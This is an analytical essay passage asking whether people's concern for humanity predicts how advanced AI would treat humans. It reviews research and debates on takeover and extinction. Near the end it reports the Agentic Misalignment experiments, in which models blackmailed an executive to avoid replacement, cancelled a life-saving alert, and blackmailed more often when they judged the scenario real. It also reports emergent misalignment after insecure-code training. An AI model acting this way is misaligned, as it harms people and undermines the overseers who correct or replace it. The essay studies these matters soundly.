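Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) measured how much a ruler's personal qualities matter in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to how the economy is doing. Economic growth often changed noticeably after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but they found no such effect after the death of a democratic leader. Although growth is not the same as humane treatment, the result suggests that in a democracy it matters less who is in charge, and so it matters less whether that person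 cares about anyone.

Institutions can also give indifferent rulers a reason to act as though they cared. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He credited elections and a free press, which make it dangerous for a government to let people starve. The official from the earlier example, who cuts a food programme in a remote province, might feel nothing for the people there but still restore the programme once newspapers printed photographs of them.

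This protection depends mostly on having a vote or the sympathy of people who have one. Sen's claim is about famines within democracies, and democracies have caused or tolerated famines in their colonies. Elected governments also made most of the aid cuts of 2025, and the people who relied on that aid could not vote them out.

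## Whether the premise supports claims about how AI would treat humanity

Nobody could vote out an AI system that had become far more capable than its makers, just as people who depend on foreign aid cannot vote out the government that cuts it. Writers who expect such a system to treat humanity well therefore rely on what the system, or the person commanding it, would want. Several of their arguments begin with the premise that people care about humanity.

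### Learning concern from what people write

The simplest argument is that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will absorb people's concern for humanity from its training. The model learns by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of human writing. People care about one another, and their writing expresses this.

The argument needs at most the majority claim, that most people care about strangers to some degree. It might not need even that, because the model learns from what people write, regardless of what they feel. Hume thought that people's moral opinions were more impartial than their feelings, so a model that learned from those opinions could turn out kinder than the people who wrote them.

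The argument's weak step is the inference that a program that can predict what people write will also care about them. To predict how a letter of condolence continues, a program must represent what grief is like and what a kind person would say about it. The same program must also predict how a torturer's memoir continues. Even if every human being loved humanity, a program could learn to describe that love accurately without acting on it, just as a swindler can understand a widow's fears without caring about her.

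If a program learned concern for others from people, it would probably also learn their partiality towards their own groups. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". In their main analysis, the "We are" sentences were 93 per cent more likely to be positive than the "They are" sentences, which were 115 per cent more likely to be negative. Nearly all the models that had only learned to predict text showed this bias. It was weaker or absent in many that developers had trained further, usually to give answers that people rated highly. The bias grew when the researchers trained models on partisan Twitter posts, but was smaller when they first removed the most hostile or self-congratulatory sentences from the posts.

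The "we" in these sentences is whatever group the writer might belong to, so the results do not show that a model has a group of its own. They do suggest that its apparent attitudes depend heavily on which texts developers choose and what they reward afterward. Developers can also remove a model's apparent kindness by accident. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When asked about unrelated topics, the retrained model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, and it gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions about a fifth of the time. The original model had learned from the same human writing but did not give such answers.

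### Modelling others with one's own machinery

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested another reason AI might care about others on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He thinks people have empathy, even for animals, because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which is the most efficient way to do it. If efficiency leads AI systems to the same solution, they should come to care as well. He also expects AI to be sentient, so he thinks it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans.

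This argument needs only the capacity claim, that people are able to care about any stranger. But the mechanism has to work in machines too, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that it does. They argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. Their account of people in *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the book's online supplement, is much like Sutskever's. Early humans needed to predict friends and rivals, and each could use their own brain as a template for everyone else's. They came to feel some of what they simulated, which is why we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI has no human body and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it must learn to model people as something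 unlike itself.

That objection is less convincing for language models than for AI in general. A language model spends most of its training predicting people, and if it later forms a model of itself, it may well reuse the representations it formed of them. But it could represent itself and people in the same way without caring about them. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), a master's thesis, describes the mechanism in people as the basis of emotional contagion, and a funeral guest can catch the parents' grief without wishing them well. The thesis reports shared representations of self and other in small neural networks, but the networks were playing a game designed to encourage cooperation and may have cooperated because the game rewarded it.

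Another experiment shows how hard it is to tell care from confusion. Carauleanu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained models so that their internal activity was more alike when they processed text about themselves and about others. They then gave the models a scenario in which a burglar asks which of two rooms holds the more valuable object. After the training, one model misdirected the burglar 17.2 per cent of the time, down from 73.6 per cent. The researchers rightly count this as a gain in honesty, but a person who cared about the owner would have lied to the burglar.

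Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, raised a different difficulty. If trillions of sentient AI systems eventually exist, humans will be a tiny fraction of sentient life, and an AI that cared about all of it might have little reason to leave humans in charge. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but thought companies should still consider it. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems. Sutskever's proposed mechanism strengthens Patel's objection, because an AI that understands others by their likeness to itself should find it easiest to empathize with other AI systems.

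Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, does not expect AI to develop concern for humans on its own. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI. He said the only model we have of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He admitted he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

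A mother's love is a strange model for concern about humanity. It is strong enough to survive great sacrifice, so an AI that felt it toward everyone would satisfy even the priority claim, which says that concern for strangers prevails over self-interest and group interest. But in people it is also among the most partial feelings, and a mother may take food from other families to feed her own. Developers would have to keep its strength but direct it toward everyone. A baby has some influence over its mother, such as making her get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and most adults would not want to live under that kind of control permanently.

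In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social feelings, argues that if humans are able to bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems should be able to as well. But those systems would need the right social motives, and he says nobody has yet worked out what code would produce them. If people do care about humanity as a whole, that shows only that at least one kind of brain has the property Hinton and Byrnes want to build into AI, not that their proposals for building it would succeed.

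### What humanity would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky had proposed a way around people's present selfishness. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", then act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants the diamond he thinks is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B.

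Anyone who expects an AI to protect everyone by following humanity's improved wishes is assuming that people would care about everyone if they reflected well enough, that their improved wishes would agree, and that the AI would carry them out. The first assumption must hold for nearly everyone, since a wish that a large minority rejects is hardly humanity's. No survey can test it, because it concerns what people would care about after reflection they haven't done. A nationalist who believes that people everywhere should put their own country first might never find an inconsistency in that view, however long they reflected.

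A version of the proposal could work even if no one cared about anyone else. Suppose everyone is completely selfish and the AI adds up people's wishes instead of looking for agreement. Eight billion people each want to live well, so the AI would favour a world in which they all do. Concern for others would then matter mainly for those whose wishes the AI leaves out, such as animals and people not yet born.

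The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that extrapolation has a single result. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), he points out that a person can be idealised in many ways, and that the resulting selves may disagree. Someone who hears the same arguments in a different order might reach different values, and their present values may not determine which idealised self to follow. He has also used one of Yudkowsky's arguments to challenge the hope that people would agree. If an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the world by pursuing them with enormous power, two people whose values differ slightly after reflection should each fear what the other would do with such power.

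Yudkowsky and Soares say that facts can settle some disputes, as when legislators with opposed politics learned that leaded petrol was damaging children's brains. They accept that perfect agreement seems too much to expect, even from people who know everything, but they think a large majority would choose that not everyone dies. That is probably true, but not wanting everyone to die is much weaker than wanting everyone to be treated well. People could all agree that humanity should survive and still disagree about whether to let in a family of refugees.

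More knowledge might also undermine the values people start with. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true, but the person has lost any justification for it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection gave us our values in much the same way, regardless of whether they are correct. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial but think anyone choosing values for an AI has to take them into account.

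They suggest, for example, that designers might leave out some people's preferences if those preferences had been thoroughly shaped by discredited beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. The result would be kinder to strangers, but partly because the designers had decided that partiality was a mistake. The same reasoning would also discredit parents' love for their children, which Hamilton's rule explains very well. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution discredits egoism but not universal benevolence. The most ambitious versions of the argument discredit every value, including any the designers could have used to correct the rest.

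Designers could not easily keep such arguments from an AI, either. Dale and Saad expect a capable system to find the information on the internet, or to notice that someone has hidden it and ask why. An AI that started with humanity's considered wishes could therefore reason its way to something else.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

The dispute that bears most directly on weak concern began in the comments on an essay by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms. He argued that people do care slightly about weak creatures getting what they want, and guessed that humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to this, though cows get only a small part of it. Since humans are the only intelligent minds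 we have observed, he thought it would be surprising if AI systems cared a million times less. A very powerful AI could keep people alive using almost none of its resources, so he concluded that even an AI that had seized control might well spare us.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He was arguing against people who thought such deaths were almost certain.

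His premise about people is the majority claim with a very low bar, and the earlier evidence supports it. He does not need the priority claim, because the AI would give up so little to spare humanity. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and require it to give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The AI might otherwise kill everyone as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. One reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, another of Soares's essays, estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources on security and face almost no risk of serious trouble from humanity.

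Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that being able to spare the resources for something is no reason to do it. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because you ask. This is a good answer to anyone who argues only from how little an AI would give up, but a weaker one to Christiano, who supposes that the AI cares slightly. Arnault might well pay $77 to save a life if given the choice.

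The question is then how likely an AI is to care at all. Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that many other traits could have served the purpose that kindness served for our ancestors. He and Yudkowsky imagine aliens who were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups. These aliens might have tracked kinship exactly and made explicit deals, without developing any general goodwill toward others. Soares and Yudkowsky also think human kindness comes partly from culture, including the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God.

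Christiano thinks this list of accidents supports his side. If ten separate features of human history each made people a little kinder, some of the accidents in the histories of other minds should also produce kindness. AI systems learn by imitating people, and their developers reward them for at least appearing kind. He accepts that long training in situations where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

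Both sides are guessing from a single example. I give more weight to the resemblance between language models and people than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but that resemblance comes from training, which developers can change. Even if everyone cared about humanity, that would be little evidence about how an AI that learned mainly by succeeding at automated tasks would treat us.

Caring slightly about people also differs from spending a small share of one's resources on them. A commenter on Greenblatt's post describes an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, gains 1,000 from using a star itself, and gains 10 from giving the star to people. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But it would never give the survivors a star, because it gains more from using the star itself. If its losses per death were a billion times smaller, it would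 still care slightly about people, but it would kill them all for the use of a single star.

Greenblatt estimates an 85 per cent chance that an AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). It might not be enough if the AI was impatient, if several AI systems were racing one another, or if sparing people was such a low priority that the AI never did it. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die. His 85 per cent includes motives other than kindness, such as the hope that aliens would reward the AI for keeping humans alive. The commenter put the chance of even slight caring at no more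 than 10 to 15 per cent, with only 1 per cent coming from preferences the AI picked up in training.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares further object that an AI could care about something very close to human welfare and still do terrible things. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They add that an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to edit us, just as conservationists who want to preserve nature would probably edit out the parasites that eat animals alive.

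Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much rarer and more delicate than it is. He says most people would try another way of helping a creature if they found it hated the first, and that they don't need a complete theory of its welfare to avoid murdering it. Another participant adds that anyone afraid of getting an alien's wishes wrong can leave it alone. Soares doubts that people are this respectful. He expects that if they met young aliens, they would try to teach them friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted.

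How people treat animals is the best available test, and it offers some evidence for both sides. People build nature reserves and pass laws against cruelty, which supports Christiano's estimate. They also kill billions of chickens a year because they like the taste. One person in the discussion hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not have minded a future without them. An AI could likewise want no human to suffer without wanting humanity to continue.

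Another participant asked why an AI that inherited a trillionth of human kindness would not also inherit a trillionth of human cruelty, such as the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He had argued only that total indifference, an altruism weight α of exactly zero for humans, was unlikely. His reasons do not establish that α would be positive.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions whether safety should depend on an AI's concern for humanity at all. He agrees that alien values would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, but he thinks developers need not build such systems. A less capable AI that reliably stayed within its instructions could be safe even with quite inhuman motives. If he is right, the dispute over whether an AI would care slightly about humanity matters mainly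 when other precautions have already failed.

### A human ruler or an AI

Many people would prefer a human with overwhelming power to an AI with the same power. They think humanity would be safer under the human because people usually care about other people, while an AI might want anything. This argument needs the majority claim if the human is chosen at random. If the human is whoever actually seizes power, the claim about nearly everyone must hold even for the most ruthless people. The argument then also needs some form of the priority claim, unless the ruler could satisfy every other wish without harming anyone.

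Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively favours the view in his title. He thinks today's AI systems are kinder, more honest and more patient than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, and ordinary life still does. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and can watch it far more closely than anyone can watch a person.

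The relevant comparison is between the humans and the AI systems that would take over, and Davidson recognizes that this weakens his case. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but AI values could be almost anything. The AI systems that take over could therefore have worse values than the humans who do, even if AI systems have better values on average. Suppose we score values, with higher scores being better, so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a bell curve and only those below −1 would seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8.

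As a reason to doubt this picture, Davidson suggests that whether an agent seizes power may depend less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects laws and other people's control. Developers could fail to make an AI obedient but still make it care about human welfare. Like Althaus and Baumann, he expects the people who seize power to be worse than average. They might also torture people out of sadism or revenge, which he thinks an AI is less likely to do. He allows that a ruler with everything might have less reason to mistreat anyone.

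*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* acknowledges the main weakness of its argument, which is that future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward productivity and not kindness. In the LessWrong discussion, one reply says the argument is right if good values are easy to instil and wrong if they are hard to instil. Another points out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, a system meant to recognise tumours learned to recognise the rulers that doctors place beside them in photographs.

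The same critic argues that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unintended goals could easily cause extinction. Someone else answers that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Even Hitler needed millions of people to fight and work for him, whereas a ruler with advanced AI would need nobody. The critic replies that most of what people want, whether love or fearful obedience, involves other people. That makes extinction less likely under a human ruler, but it does not protect against tyranny, since a tyrant who wants to be feared needs people alive to fear him.

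I think the argument for preferring a human ruler to an AI one is strongest on whether humanity would survive and weakest on whether it would be treated well. Survival matters because a surviving population might one day overthrow or outlive its ruler. But even if the average citizen is as kind as Hutcheson believed, the ruler may not be. A person who rules through AI also has to make the AI obey, so preferring a human ruler doesn't avoid the problem of controlling AI.

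### How language models choose between people

These arguments concern systems that mostly do not exist yet, but researchers can test how existing language models treat different people. The best-known result comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then gave each outcome the score that best predicted the choices. From the scores for saving different numbers of people, they calculated how many lives in one country a model would exchange for one in another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that lives in Nigeria and Pakistan were worth more than lives in China, and that GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's.

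The pattern differs from ordinary human partiality, since American lives came near the bottom of GPT-4o's ranking even though an American company built the model, largely from English text. The model may have learned to associate some countries with greater need, or its training against prejudice may have overcorrected. In October 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied the same method to newer models and reported that most still weighted lives unequally, though xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to equality.

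But the method makes the model choose between two outcomes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in how they presented questions could greatly change the values that models appeared to hold. When they let GPT-4o call two outcomes equally good, it usually did so when comparing lives in different countries. Someone who values all lives equally but has to pick one every time might also choose by faint association, and a thousand such choices can look like a firm ranking. The ten-to-one figure is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans, but it is still evidence of a bias that could matter when a system really has to choose.

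Models may also favour text that resembles their own. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, had language models choose between products, research papers and films based on short descriptions. The models preferred descriptions written by other language models, and did so more often than human judges did. This could reflect style rather than loyalty to AI, but a person whose job application lost to a machine-written one would be just as badly off either way.

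A model's answers to moral questions may not reliably predict what it does. Developers train models to give acceptable answers to these questions, and may train them separately to complete tasks. A question about the value of a life usually gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, while a task may include a goal that conflicts with someone's welfare. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) used scenarios from twelve countries and found that the values models endorsed often did not match the actions they chose. The models only chose these actions in text and did not carry them out.

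For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at a fictional company. In one test, emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did so in most. In a more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and in at least some runs most of the models cancelled the alert that would have saved him. Anthropic stresses that these situations were artificial and left the models few other options. Newer models may also behave differently.

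Telling the models not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but did not stop it. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It used blackmail in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested, and in 55.1 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real.
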